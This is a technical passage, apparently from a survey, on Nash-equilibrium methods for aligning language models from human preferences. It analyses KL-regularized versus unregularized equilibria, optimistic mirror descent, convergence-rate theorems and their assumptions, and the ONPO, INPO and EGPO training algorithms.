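Liu and colleagues want the original game's equilibrium because it wins at least half the time against every policy, a property they call robust alignment and one the regularized equilibrium lacks. The MPO paper adds that a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but leads to a policy that may misrepresent what people prefer. Chen and colleagues say that regularization unavoidably biases the solution, and they drop the penalty and use an optimistic method.

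A game with two responses shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 60% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, but the reference policy gives $y_1$ only 1% of the time. In the original game's equilibrium, $y_1$ has probability 1. In the regularized equilibrium, the odds of $y_1$ are the reference's odds multiplied by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, this raises the probability of $y_1$ from 1% to 2.7%. The policy still gives $y_2$ 97% of the time, so an opponent who always answers $y_1$ wins almost 60% of comparisons. With a moving reference, the odds grow by the same factor in every round, so the probability of $y_1$ reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten. COMAL's theorem doesn't cover this game, because $y_2$ has zero probability in the original equilibrium, but the method still converges.

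In the MPO paper's language model experiments, training with a moving reference also did clearly better than training with a fixed one. This comparison can't show that the original equilibrium is the better target, because a fixed reference also limits how far the model can improve in a short run.

The same two-response game also gives a reason to stay close to the reference. If 51% of people prefer $y_1$, the original equilibrium always gives $y_1$, and if 49% do, it never does. When the data cannot distinguish 51% from 49%, chance determines which of these policies is learned. The regularized equilibrium at $\beta=0.1$ changes little between the two cases, giving $y_1$ 1.1% of the time at 51% and 0.9% at 49%.

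Such errors are likely to be larger far from the reference, where Munos and colleagues argue that a learned preference model is less accurate. A policy that optimizes against such a model moves toward responses whose win rates the model overestimates, a problem called over-optimization. The penalty limits this by keeping every probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference, but at $\beta=2.2\times10^{-7}$ that limit has no practical effect. A moving reference also removes the limit, because each round's policy stays near the previous one but can drift any distance from the original reference over many rounds. Tiapkin and colleagues keep the original reference to limit this drift, and their proximal method adds the previous policy as a second anchor for stability.

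The regularized equilibrium also retains part of the guarantee that Liu and colleagues want. No opponent has a positive payoff against it in the regularized game, which means that for every policy $\pi'$

$$\pi'^\top P\pi^*_\beta\le\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

The regularized game's equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy that is at least as close to the reference. Choosing between it and the original game's equilibrium depends partly on which opponents the guarantee should cover.

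It also depends on how good the preference data are. If every estimated margin is within $\delta$ of the truth, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game can have a true gap of up to $2\delta$. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.001 would therefore require margins accurate to 0.0005. Even getting the standard error that low for a single pair of responses takes about a million comparisons. Lowering $\beta$ until the bias is well below the error in the data requires many more updates and improves the overall guarantee very little.

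## Optimistic updates: reusing the last gradient as a forecast

An extragradient update evaluates preferences twice, once for the trial step and once for the real step. Optimistic mirror descent skips the first evaluation. It takes the trial step using the margins left over from the previous update, on the assumption that they have changed little since then. In the original game the two steps are

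$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_{t-1/2})(y)},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_{t+1/2})(y)} .$$

The only change from extragradient is that $P\pi_{t-1/2}$ replaces $P\pi_t$ in the trial step. The first update has no earlier margins to reuse, so we set $\pi_{-1/2}=\pi_0$. After that, each update needs one new evaluation, $P\pi_{t+1/2}$, which serves both the real step and the next trial step.

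Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) developed the method for online learning, where the reused payoffs act as a forecast of the next ones, and Syrgkanis and colleagues (2015) applied it to games. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) traces an earlier version with additive steps to Popov (1980). The multiplicative version above is called optimistic multiplicative weights or optimistic Hedge.

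Eliminating $\pi_t$ leaves a single formula for the trial policies:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto\pi_{t-1/2}(y)\,e^{\eta\,(2P\pi_{t-1/2}-P\pi_{t-3/2})(y)} .$$

The exponent extrapolates the margins by repeating their last change. The update therefore approximates the implicit step, which uses the margins against the policy it produces. In the three-response game with $\eta=0.5$ and starting policy $(0.500,0.250,0.250)$, the margin of $y_1$ is 0 against the starting policy and $-0.0156$ against the first trial policy. Extrapolation predicts a margin of $-0.0312$ against the next trial policy, $(0.492,0.222,0.285)$, and the actual margin is $-0.0315$.

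Because the update uses two sets of margins, its error near equilibrium has two multipliers. One is small and its effect disappears within a few updates. For steps up to $\sqrt3$, the other has modulus

$$|\lambda|=\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\eta^2/3}}{2}} .$$

At $\eta=0.5$ this is 0.989, about the same as the 0.990 of extragradient, while plain mirror descent spirals outward. Optimistic mirror descent takes about 210 evaluations to reduce a small error tenfold, and extragradient takes about 450. However, optimistic mirror descent spirals outward for step sizes above 2, compared with 3.46 for extragradient.

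With a language model, optimistic updates reduce the number of comparisons but not the amount of training. Each update still produces two new policies, so a developer who fits each one separately trains as often as with extragradient.

### How the forecast errors cancel

The average policy converges faster than under mirror descent because, in self-play, payoffs change only when the policy does. To see how this helps, take the logarithm of both steps and combine them. For any fixed policy $\pi$,

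$$\begin{aligned}\eta\,\pi^\top P\pi_{t+1/2}={}&\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{t+1})\\&-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_{t+1/2})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_t)\\&+\eta\,(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_{t+1/2})^\top P(\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi_{t-1/2}) .\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand side is $\pi$'s advantage over the trial policy. On the right, the first line telescopes when summed over successive updates, the second line is negative, and the third is the error from an inaccurate forecast.

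Let $d=\|\pi_{t+1/2}-\pi_{t-1/2}\|_1$. The policies $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1/2}$ start from the same point and differ only in the margins they respond to, so the distance between them is at most $\eta d/2$. The cost of the forecast is then at most $\eta^2d^2/4$. Splitting $d$ at $\pi_t$ and applying Pinsker's inequality to each part gives

$$\frac{\eta^2d^2}{4}\le\eta^2\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1/2}\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t-1/2})\right].$$

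Both of these divergences also occur with a minus sign, the first in the same update and the second in the one before. For $\eta\le1$ they cancel the cost of every forecast, and only the telescoping terms remain. The average of the trial policies therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_T)\le\frac{2D}{\eta T},$$

where $D$ is the logarithm of one over the smallest starting probability. From $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$ with a step of 1, this guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 280 evaluations. Mirror-Prox needs about 390.

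Syrgkanis and colleagues call the underlying property "regret bounded by variation in utilities". An unpredictable opponent could make the forecasts wrong while the learner's own policy stayed the same, leaving nothing to cancel the errors. This cannot happen in self-play, because the learner's opponent is its own policy.

### ONPO and its printed constant

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this update to language models. Its method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), fits both policies by regression on the same batch of comparisons. The paper proves that with the step $\eta=\min\{1/2,\sqrt D\}$, the average policy's gap is at most $4\sqrt D/T$.

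The rate of $1/T$ is right, but the proof doesn't support the factor $\sqrt D$. It bounds the regret by

$$\frac D\eta+\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\|r_t-r_{t-1}\|_\infty^2-\frac1{4\eta}\sum_{t=2}^T\|\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\|_1^2 ,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the trial policy of round $t$ and $r_t$ lists the win rate of each response against it. For $\eta\le1/2$ the sums cancel, except for a first-round term of at most $\eta$, which leaves $D/\eta+\eta$. A step of $\sqrt D$ would turn this into $2\sqrt D$, and doubling it for the two roles gives the printed bound. But the theorem uses that step only when $D\le1/4$, and $D$ is at least $\log2\approx0.69$ whenever a prompt has two or more responses. The step is therefore always $1/2$, and the proof gives

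$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_T)\le\frac{4D+1}{T} .$$

A simple game violates the printed bound, so no proof could establish its constant. Suppose $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ but starts with probability $e^{-D}$. The two margins always differ by $1/2$, so with a step of $1/2$ the log-odds of $y_1$ rise by $1/4$ per update, and $y_1$ needs about $4D$ updates to become as common as $y_2$. For 100-token responses, $D=1{,}150$, which gives 4,600 updates. The average policy over those updates has a gap above 0.99, while the printed bound is 0.03.

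For the same $D$, the corrected bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 460,000 updates instead of 14,000. The language-model runs of Zhang and colleagues last three or five iterations. At that length both bounds are far above 1, the largest possible gap, so they are uninformative about these runs.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) extends the optimistic approach to conversations and multi-step reasoning. In this setting, a player's payoff is not linear in its policy, because an early choice affects which situations arise later. The paper's algorithm, OMPO, instead updates occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action in it. The payoff is linear in each player's occupancy measure, as the cancellation argument requires. OMPO reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates, and it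 also needs only one player because the game is symmetric.

### Does the penalty have to go?

Zhang and colleagues explain that ONPO has no KL penalty because their proof does not work with one. In the regularized game, a response's payoff includes its log-ratio to the reference, so the change in payoffs between updates includes $\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{t-1}(y))$. For a rare response, this term can be large even when the two policies are close in $\ell_1$ distance, so the negative terms in the proof cannot cancel it. Zhang and colleagues add that keeping each update close to the previous policy already serves the penalty's purpose. However, the policy can still drift, as it does with a moving reference.

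The obstacle comes from how the penalty enters the update. The geometric mixture $m_t$ from Nash-MD and EGPO removes it here too. Replace $\pi_t$ by $m_t$ as the starting point of both optimistic steps. The identity behind EGPO's proof still holds, and the forecast error again involves only preferences. Tracking the quantity

$$\Phi_t=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t-1/2})$$

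and applying the bound on $\eta^2d^2/4$ gives

$$\Phi_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\beta)\,\Phi_t\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad\eta^2+\eta\beta\le1 .$$

The last policy therefore converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium with one evaluation per update. At $\beta=0.1$, the condition allows a step of 0.95. With that step, the policy goes from the reference to a divergence of 0.01 in about 62 evaluations, compared with about 130 for EGPO. Cen and colleagues prove a similar rate for the two-player version with an entropy bonus.

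Without a penalty, a guarantee for the last policy requires more assumptions. The NeurIPS 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' ONPO paper adds a theorem that, with a step size of at most $1/8$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ is of order $C^{-t}$ for some constant $C>1$. The theorem assumes that the equilibrium is unique, and its proof relies on the analysis of Wei and colleagues (2020), who made the same assumption.

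Uniqueness is a strong requirement for language. If the equilibrium uses a response that has a paraphrase people like exactly as much, moving probability from one to the other gives another equilibrium. $C$ also depends on the game, and the theorem doesn't specify how close it is to 1.

### A burn-in phase, then linear convergence

The identity behind the cancellation already keeps the last policy from spiralling outward. Let $\pi$ be an equilibrium $\pi^*$ of the original game. It never loses on average, so the left-hand side is not negative, and for steps below 1 the quantity

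$$\Theta_t=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+\eta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t-1/2})$$

falls at every update that changes the policy. Chen and colleagues use this fact, adapted from Wei and colleagues, as the starting point for a convergence rate. They write the update in terms of a vector of scores $\theta$, from which a softmax produces the policy:

$$\theta_{t+1/2}=\theta_t+\eta P\pi_{t-1/2},\qquad\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta P\pi_{t+1/2} .$$

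These are the optimistic steps above in logarithmic form. Each is a simple addition, with no inner loss to minimize.

Their theorem assumes that at least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability, instead of assuming that the equilibrium is unique. If there are several equilibria, $\pi^*$ is the one with the smallest divergence from the starting policy, and it stays the nearest by this measure throughout training. Two constants describe the game. The first, $q$, is the smallest probability in $\pi^*$, and the second, $\kappa$, measures how strongly the margins react to an error. If a policy is at $\ell_1$ distance $a$ from its nearest equilibrium, some response has a margin against it of absolute value at least $\kappa a$.

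For any step below 1, the theorem guarantees linear convergence after a burn-in of $T_0$ updates. Leaving out factors that matter only for steps close to 1 or extremely small ones,

$$T_0=O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)^3\,\eta^2\,|Y|^2}{\kappa^4q^6}\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)\le q\,e^{-\Omega(\eta^2q^3\kappa^2)(t-T_0)}\quad\text{for } t\ge T_0 .$$

The notation $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least a constant times".

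The analysis of Wei and colleagues depends exponentially on $1/q$. Its burn-in has the factor $e^{4\log|Y|/q}$ instead of $|Y|^2/q^6$, and its rate has $e^{-3\log|Y|/q}$ instead of $q^3$. With ten responses and a smallest equilibrium probability of 5%, replacing the exponential factors with the polynomial ones lowers the burn-in factor from $10^{80}$ to about $6\times10^9$ and raises the rate factor from $10^{-60}$ to about $10^{-4}$.

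The new constants are still pessimistic, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-response game, $q=1/3$ and $\kappa=3/8$, so at $\eta=0.5$ the expression $\eta^2q^3\kappa^2$ is 0.0013, while the divergence actually shrinks by about 2.1% per update near equilibrium. The policy $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$ needs no burn-in because its divergence of 0.057 is already below $q$, the threshold at which the linear phase begins.

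### Two kinds of slow progress

The burn-in exists because a policy can be far from equilibrium and still barely move. The amount of progress depends on the variance of the margins under the current policy,

$$V_t=\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,(P\pi_t)(y)^2 .$$

When $\pi^*$ has full support, a small step of plain mirror descent increases the divergence by about $\eta^2V_t/2$. The forecast subtracts about $\eta^2V_t$, so the optimistic update reduces the divergence by about $\eta^2V_t/2$. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that the reduction lies between $\eta^2V_t/20$ and $5\eta^2V_t/4$. Their proof requires very small steps, below about 0.0045 in the three-response game.

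If a common response wins or loses by a clear margin, which Chen and colleagues call the subgame case, $V_t$ is large and the divergence falls quickly. In their marginal case, the common responses nearly tie with the current policy, and the responses that would beat it are too rare to matter yet.

Suppose the policy in the three-response game gives $y_2$ and $y_3$ probability $10^{-6}$ each and $y_1$ the rest. Its divergence from equilibrium is 8.1. Response $y_3$ beats the policy almost every time, but it is so rare that at $\eta=0.5$ the first update lowers the divergence by only about $6\times10^{-8}$.

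Meanwhile, the log-probability of $y_3$ rises by about $1/4$ with each update. After 55 updates $y_3$ is as common as $y_1$, and the policy starts to change rapidly. In general, a response with probability $p$ and margin $m$ takes roughly $\log(1/p)/(\eta m)$ updates to become common.

A proof that uses only the divergence doesn't capture this build-up. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second measure of progress, based on log-probabilities, which changes in proportion to the square of the largest margin, however rare the response with that margin is. They combine the two measures to show that the policy always makes progress by one or the other, which lets them avoid the exponential constants.

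### The full-support assumption

The assumption that some equilibrium $\pi^*$ gives every response positive probability implies that every response ties with $\pi^*$, so $P\pi^*=0$, as in the analysis of mirror descent's outward spiral.

A language model with a softmax output gives positive probability to every string of tokens, so $Y$ includes gibberish. Under the assumption, a string of random characters would win half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, and some equilibrium policy would sometimes answer with it.

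Even among sensible responses, the assumption rarely holds by chance. Suppose all margins are independent and each is equally likely to favor either response. If the number of responses $n$ is even, $P\pi=0$ almost surely has only the zero solution. If $n$ is odd, it has one nonzero solution up to scale. Reversing every comparison that involves a given response produces an equally likely matrix and flips the sign of that response's entry in the solution. All sign patterns are therefore equally likely, and the chance that every entry has the same sign, as a policy requires, is $2^{1-n}$. This is 1/4 for three responses and about 1 in 1,000 for eleven. Chen and colleagues build most of their test matrices around randomly drawn full-support policies, which guarantees that the assumption holds.

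The guarantee also weakens as the number of possible responses $|Y|$ grows. The smallest of $|Y|$ probabilities is at most $1/|Y|$, so the guaranteed rate is at most of order $\eta^2/|Y|^3$, which is around $10^{-1500}$ per update for 100-token responses. The theorem is therefore more informative when $Y$ is a short list of serious candidate answers than when it contains all possible strings.

The method can still work when the theorem's assumption fails. Suppose the three-response game has a fourth response that always loses to the other three. The equilibrium gives this response probability zero, so the theorem no longer applies. But each update multiplies its probability by about $e^{-\eta/2}$, and the policy soon behaves as it would without the fourth response. The theorem excludes this case because its proof requires a bound on how long a rare response takes to become common again, and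 no such bound exists for a response whose probability goes to zero.

### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

A rate that held for all games would be more useful than one with unknown constants. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that optimistic multiplicative weights has none. Their counterexample is a two-player game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the row player pays the column player the entry

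$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\delta&\tfrac12\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the unique equilibrium, the row player chooses the first row with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, and the column player chooses each column about half the time. For every sufficiently small $\delta$, the duality gap of the last policies is still above a fixed constant after $1/\delta$ updates.

The update is slow because it accumulates evidence from past rounds. Starting from uniform policies, the row player soon chooses the first row almost always. The first column is then better for the column player, but only by $\delta$, so the column player needs on the order of $1/\delta$ updates to move toward it. Meanwhile, the first row remains better, and the row player accumulates evidence in its favor. Once the column player passes its equilibrium policy, the second row becomes better, but the row player needs a similar number of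 updates to outweigh the accumulated evidence. During those updates, the column player moves far beyond equilibrium. In a simulation with $\delta=0.01$, the probability of the first row came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits.

This game has different players with different options, so it isn't yet a preference game. A preference game with two responses can't behave this way, because the more popular response simply takes over. Four responses are enough, however. Let each response be a pair $(i,j)$, a row to play in one role and a column to play in the other, and let a fair coin assign the roles:

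$$P\big((i,j),(k,l)\big)=\tfrac12\left(A_{kj}-A_{il}\right).$$

The margin of $(i,j)$ is then the sum of a term in $i$ and a term in $j$. A policy that starts uniform therefore always chooses $i$ and $j$ independently, and the two choices follow the two players' updates exactly, with half the step size. The duality gaps are also equal, so the lower bound also holds for learning from preferences.

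The four-response game satisfies Chen and colleagues' assumption because it has an equilibrium with full support. The smallest probability in that equilibrium is about $\delta/2$, so their burn-in bound is at least of order $1/\delta^6$, far longer than the $1/\delta$ updates for which Cai and colleagues prove that the gap stays large. Both theorems can hold because the number of updates needed depends on the game. Chen and colleagues show that the policy converges linearly after enough updates on any fixed game that satisfies their assumption, while Cai and colleagues show that no fixed number of updates is enough for every game.

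A KL penalty avoids this problem by gradually reducing the influence of old margins. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the log-probabilities depend on the sum of all past margins, and the oldest count as much as the newest. When each step starts from the mixture $m_t$, every update multiplies the weight of earlier margins by $1-\eta\beta$, so at $\eta\beta=0.05$ their weight halves about every 14 updates. The bounds for the regularized game therefore give the same rate for every preference matrix. Removing the penalty replaces this uniform rate with one that may be much faster in the long run but may take arbitrarily long to begin.

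### How slow, and by which measure

For games with a unique full-support equilibrium, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove a linear rate with a constant that is exponentially small in $1/q$, and describe this dependence as optimal. The details of both results show that this is compatible with the polynomial constants of Chen and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues derive their rate from a bound on single updates. Each update shrinks the divergence by a fraction proportional to $\eta^2m_t^2$, where $m_t$ is the smallest probability in the current policies. Near equilibrium $m_t$ is about $q$, so this fraction is polynomial in $q$. Their bound for the whole run has an exponential constant because it uses the smallest value that $m_t$ could ever take. Chen and colleagues avoid this constant by showing that rare responses quickly regain probability when they beat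 the policy. The matching lower bound covers only the first $T$ updates of a game chosen for that $T$, so it doesn't rule out a faster rate later.

The same paper shows that the speed of convergence depends on how error is measured. For every $T$, there is a game with two actions per player in which the first $T$ policies, starting from uniform, all stay more than $1/3$ away from equilibrium in total variation distance, summed over both players. Yet for all games of this size with a full-support equilibrium, the smallest duality gap among the first $T$ policies is at most of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. At least one of these policies is therefore hard to beat, even when its probabilities are far from those of the equilibrium. To find that policy, a developer would have to estimate how well the best opponent does against each saved model.

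### Convergence for every preference game

None of the linear rates covers games that have several equilibria, none with full support. One way to construct such a game is to start with a game whose unique equilibrium omits some responses and duplicate a response that the equilibrium uses. Orabona proved in June 2026 that the last policy converges in these games too. The result covers all smooth convex-concave problems over probability distributions and allows any constant step below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the payoffs change. In a preference game $L=1/2$, so the result allows any constant step below $2/3$. It gives no convergence rate, as expected from the lower bound of Cai and colleagues.

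The proof starts like the argument about $\Theta_t$. The total movement is finite, so the distance between successive policies shrinks to zero. With additive steps, as in Popov's method, this implies that every limit point of the sequence is an equilibrium. With multiplicative steps, the policy may slow down simply because it is near the boundary of the set of policies, where a response whose probability should grow is still extremely rare.

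If the policies were known to converge, this could not happen. The probability of a response that beat the limit would eventually grow by a constant factor at every update, so it could not go to zero. But the proof cannot assume convergence, because that is what it has to establish. Orabona instead uses a lemma, found with the help of ChatGPT, that no response whose probability goes to zero can beat a policy to which the sequence keeps returning.

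Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove that the last policies converge at a linear rate in games with many players whose interests conflict in a balanced way. They don't assume a unique equilibrium, and they also cover extragradient updates and determine which equilibrium each starting point leads to. But a two-player zero-sum game belongs to this class only if it has a full-support equilibrium. Applying the theorem to learning from preferences therefore requires the same condition as Chen and colleagues' theorem, under which even gibberish must tie with the equilibrium.

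Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, shows that each player's regret stays bounded however long the game lasts, even if the game is not zero-sum. The proof gives no explicit value for the constant. In a preference game, the cancellation argument already bounds the regret by $D/\eta$, so the theorem matters mainly for alignment problems that are not zero-sum. It concerns average play, so the last policy may still be far from equilibrium.

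### Turning the average into the last policy

The slow-convergence theorem applies to particular algorithms, and a modified algorithm can avoid it. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) let each player play the running average of the policies that optimistic multiplicative weights produces, so the last policy of the new method is the average policy of the old one. This policy's duality gap is of order $\log|Y|/T$ after any number of updates $T$, with no constants that depend on the game.

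The old method still needs to know the payoffs against its own current policy $\pi_t$, although the opponent now plays the average $\bar\pi_t$. Since payoffs are linear, each player can recover them by subtraction:

$$P\pi_t=t\,P\bar\pi_t-(t-1)\,P\bar\pi_{t-1} .$$

This is valuable when the players are independent and observe only their own payoffs. In self-play, one developer controls both sides and can evaluate $P\pi_t$ directly, so the reduction amounts to releasing the average policy. With language models, releasing the average brings back the need to store and run all past models. The developer could instead train a new model to imitate the average, but the theorem doesn't cover the imitation error.

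Subtraction also magnifies noise. If each estimate of a margin has an independent standard error of 0.01, the recovered margin at update 1,000 has a standard error of about 14, even though a true margin is at most $1/2$. When players observe only the outcomes of their own choices, Cai and colleagues use a separate estimation procedure, and the guaranteed rate slows from $1/T$ to about $T^{-1/5}$.

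## From exact probabilities to neural networks

The updates so far treat a policy as a table with one adjustable entry per response. In this form, plain mirror descent in the regularized game is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta(P\pi_t)(y)}}{Z_t}.$$

We can't apply this formula directly to a language model. The normalizer $Z_t$ is a sum over all possible responses, and there are about $10^{500}$ of them if responses are 100 tokens long. The margin $(P\pi_t)(y)$ is also unknown, because people compare one response with another, not with a whole policy. Finally, a neural network doesn't store a separate probability for each response, so training it on one response changes the probabilities of many others.

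Nash-MD must also sample from its opponent, the geometric mixture $m_t$. Sampling whole responses exactly would again require a sum over all responses, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation.

### INPO: from the update to single comparisons

Zhang and colleagues get rid of the normalizer by working with pairs of responses. Dividing the update for $y$ by the update for $y'$ cancels $Z_t$. Take logarithms and collect everything except the margins on one side:

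$$h_t(\pi;y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-(1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}-\eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} .$$

The new policy satisfies $h_t(\pi_{t+1};y,y')=\eta\left[(P\pi_t)(y)-(P\pi_t)(y')\right]$ for every pair. No other policy does, because the ratios between probabilities, together with the fact that they sum to one, determine all of them. The new policy is therefore the unique minimizer of

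$$L_t(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\Big(h_t(\pi;y,y')-\eta\left[(P\pi_t)(y)-(P\pi_t)(y')\right]\Big)^2\right].$$

This loss uses only log-probabilities that the models can compute, but it still contains the unknown margins. INPO replaces them with the outcome of one comparison. If $y_w$ is the response that wins the comparison and $y_l$ the one that loses, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\Big(h_t(\pi;y_w,y_l)-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2\right].$$

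The two losses differ only by a constant. To check this, write $h_t(\pi;y,y')$ as $g(y)-g(y')$ and expand both squares. The squared terms in $h_t$ agree, since swapping the responses only flips its sign, so the cross terms have to match. Under the new loss,

$$\mathbb E\left[h_t(\pi;y_w,y_l)\right]=\mathbb E\left[2P(y,y')\,(g(y)-g(y'))\right]=4\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[g(y)\,(P\pi_t)(y)\right].$$

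The corresponding average in $L_t$ is half as large because a policy's average margin against itself is zero. Using $\eta/2$ as the target, rather than $\eta$, compensates for this. If $y$ beats $y'$ in 60% of comparisons, the target for $h_t(\pi;y,y')$ is $\eta/2$ in those comparisons and $-\eta/2$ in the rest, which averages to $0.1\eta$, or $\eta P(y,y')$.

Both responses must come from the current policy, because the second response stands in for the opponent. If the pairs came from another policy $\mu$, the same calculation would give an update based on $P\mu$ instead of $P\pi_t$. With a fixed dataset from $\mu$, the iteration would converge to the best response to $\mu$, not to the equilibrium. In the three-response game with $\beta=0.1$ and data from $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$, the limit puts 73% probability on $y_3$, although the equilibrium is uniform.

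INPO's language-model runs depart from this requirement. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses from the current policy and hold a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. They then compare these two once more and keep the pair only if the best response wins again. This takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but the surviving pairs are no longer independent samples.

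The selection exaggerates preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, each comparison is an independent draw from the population, and the current policy produces each response half the time. The exact update raises the log-odds of $y_1$ by $0.1\eta$. After the tournament, $y_1$ is the winner in about 84% of the surviving pairs that contain both responses, so the fitted log-odds rise by about $0.34\eta$. The pull toward the reference doesn't change, so the selection has an effect similar to weakening the penalty.

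### When the inner minimization stops early

Each INPO iteration requires the exact minimizer of a loss. Zhou and colleagues call this nested optimization. A developer can only approximate the minimizer with a limited number of gradient steps, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors accumulate, although most convergence theorems ignore them.

The remaining error could be large under INPO's own settings. In the notation used here, Zhang and colleagues train with $\eta=200$ and $\beta\approx0.0017$. In the first iteration, the loss therefore sets a target change of 100 in the log-ratio between winner and loser, which would multiply their relative probability by $e^{100}$. A short training run with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ may well stop far short of that.

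Stopping short is not harmful in itself. Suppose the inner loop covers a fraction $s$ of the way to its target, in log-probability, and covers the same fraction for every response. The result is

$$\log\pi=\log\pi_t+s\eta\left[P\pi_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]+c ,$$

which is the exact update with the smaller step $s\eta$. Since INPO's nominal step is far above the limit of $4\beta$ under which a fixed step provably converges, an unfinished inner loop could even help.

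The main problem is that training reduces errors unevenly across responses. Let $e(y)$ be the error that remains in the log-probability of $y$. The inner loss exceeds its minimum by $2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)$. Because this variance is taken under the current policy, errors on responses that are rare under that policy barely affect the loss. Suppose a response has probability $10^{-6}$ under the current policy but 0.1 at equilibrium. If its log-probability is too low by 5, the loss rises by only 0.00005, while the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi)$ rises by about 0.5.

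Such errors carry over because each iteration starts from the policy the previous one produced. If every iteration adds at most $\delta$ to the divergence and the exact update removes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of it, the bound on the accumulated error levels off near $\delta/(\eta\beta)$, which is $20\delta$ at $\eta\beta=0.05$. The original game has no penalty to shrink old errors, so the bound grows by $\delta$ at every iteration.

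### EGPO as two gradient steps

Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner loop by showing that, for a table of probabilities, one gradient step on a suitable loss is already the exact update. The loss is an online version of identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023 for fitting a policy's log-ratios to preferences in a fixed dataset. Write $\phi_\theta(y)=\log\left(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$ for the policy's log-ratio to the reference. For pairs from a distribution $\rho$ and an opponent $\mu$, the loss is

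$$\mathcal L(\theta;\rho,\mu)=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\rho}\left[\Big(\phi_\theta(y)-\phi_\theta(y')-\frac{(P\mu)(y)-(P\mu)(y')}{\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

If $\rho$ gives every response positive probability, the loss is zero exactly when $\pi_\theta$ is the best response to $\mu$. When $\mu$ is the current policy, the loss is zero only at the equilibrium. The gradient treats $\mu$ as fixed even when $\mu$ is the current policy.

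Let $\theta(y)$ be a separate score for each response, from which a softmax produces the policy, and let

$$u(y)=\theta(y)-\theta_{\text{ref}}(y)-\frac{(P\mu)(y)}{\beta}$$

be the distance of each score from the best response. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta(y)$ is

$$4\rho(y)\left[u(y)-\bar u\right],$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of $u$ under $\rho$. If $\rho$ is uniform, the factor $4\rho(y)$ is $4/|Y|$ for every response, so the gradient is proportional to $u$, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. EGPO's trial step and real step then become

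$$\theta_{t+1/2}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta\beta|Y|}{4}\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t;\text{uniform},\pi_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta\beta|Y|}{4}\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t;\text{uniform},\pi_{t+1/2}) .$$

These steps are identical to the exact ones, so EGPO's linear rate for exact updates also applies here. Plain mirror descent and Nash-MD have the same one-step form, with $\pi_t$ and $m_t$ as the respective opponents.

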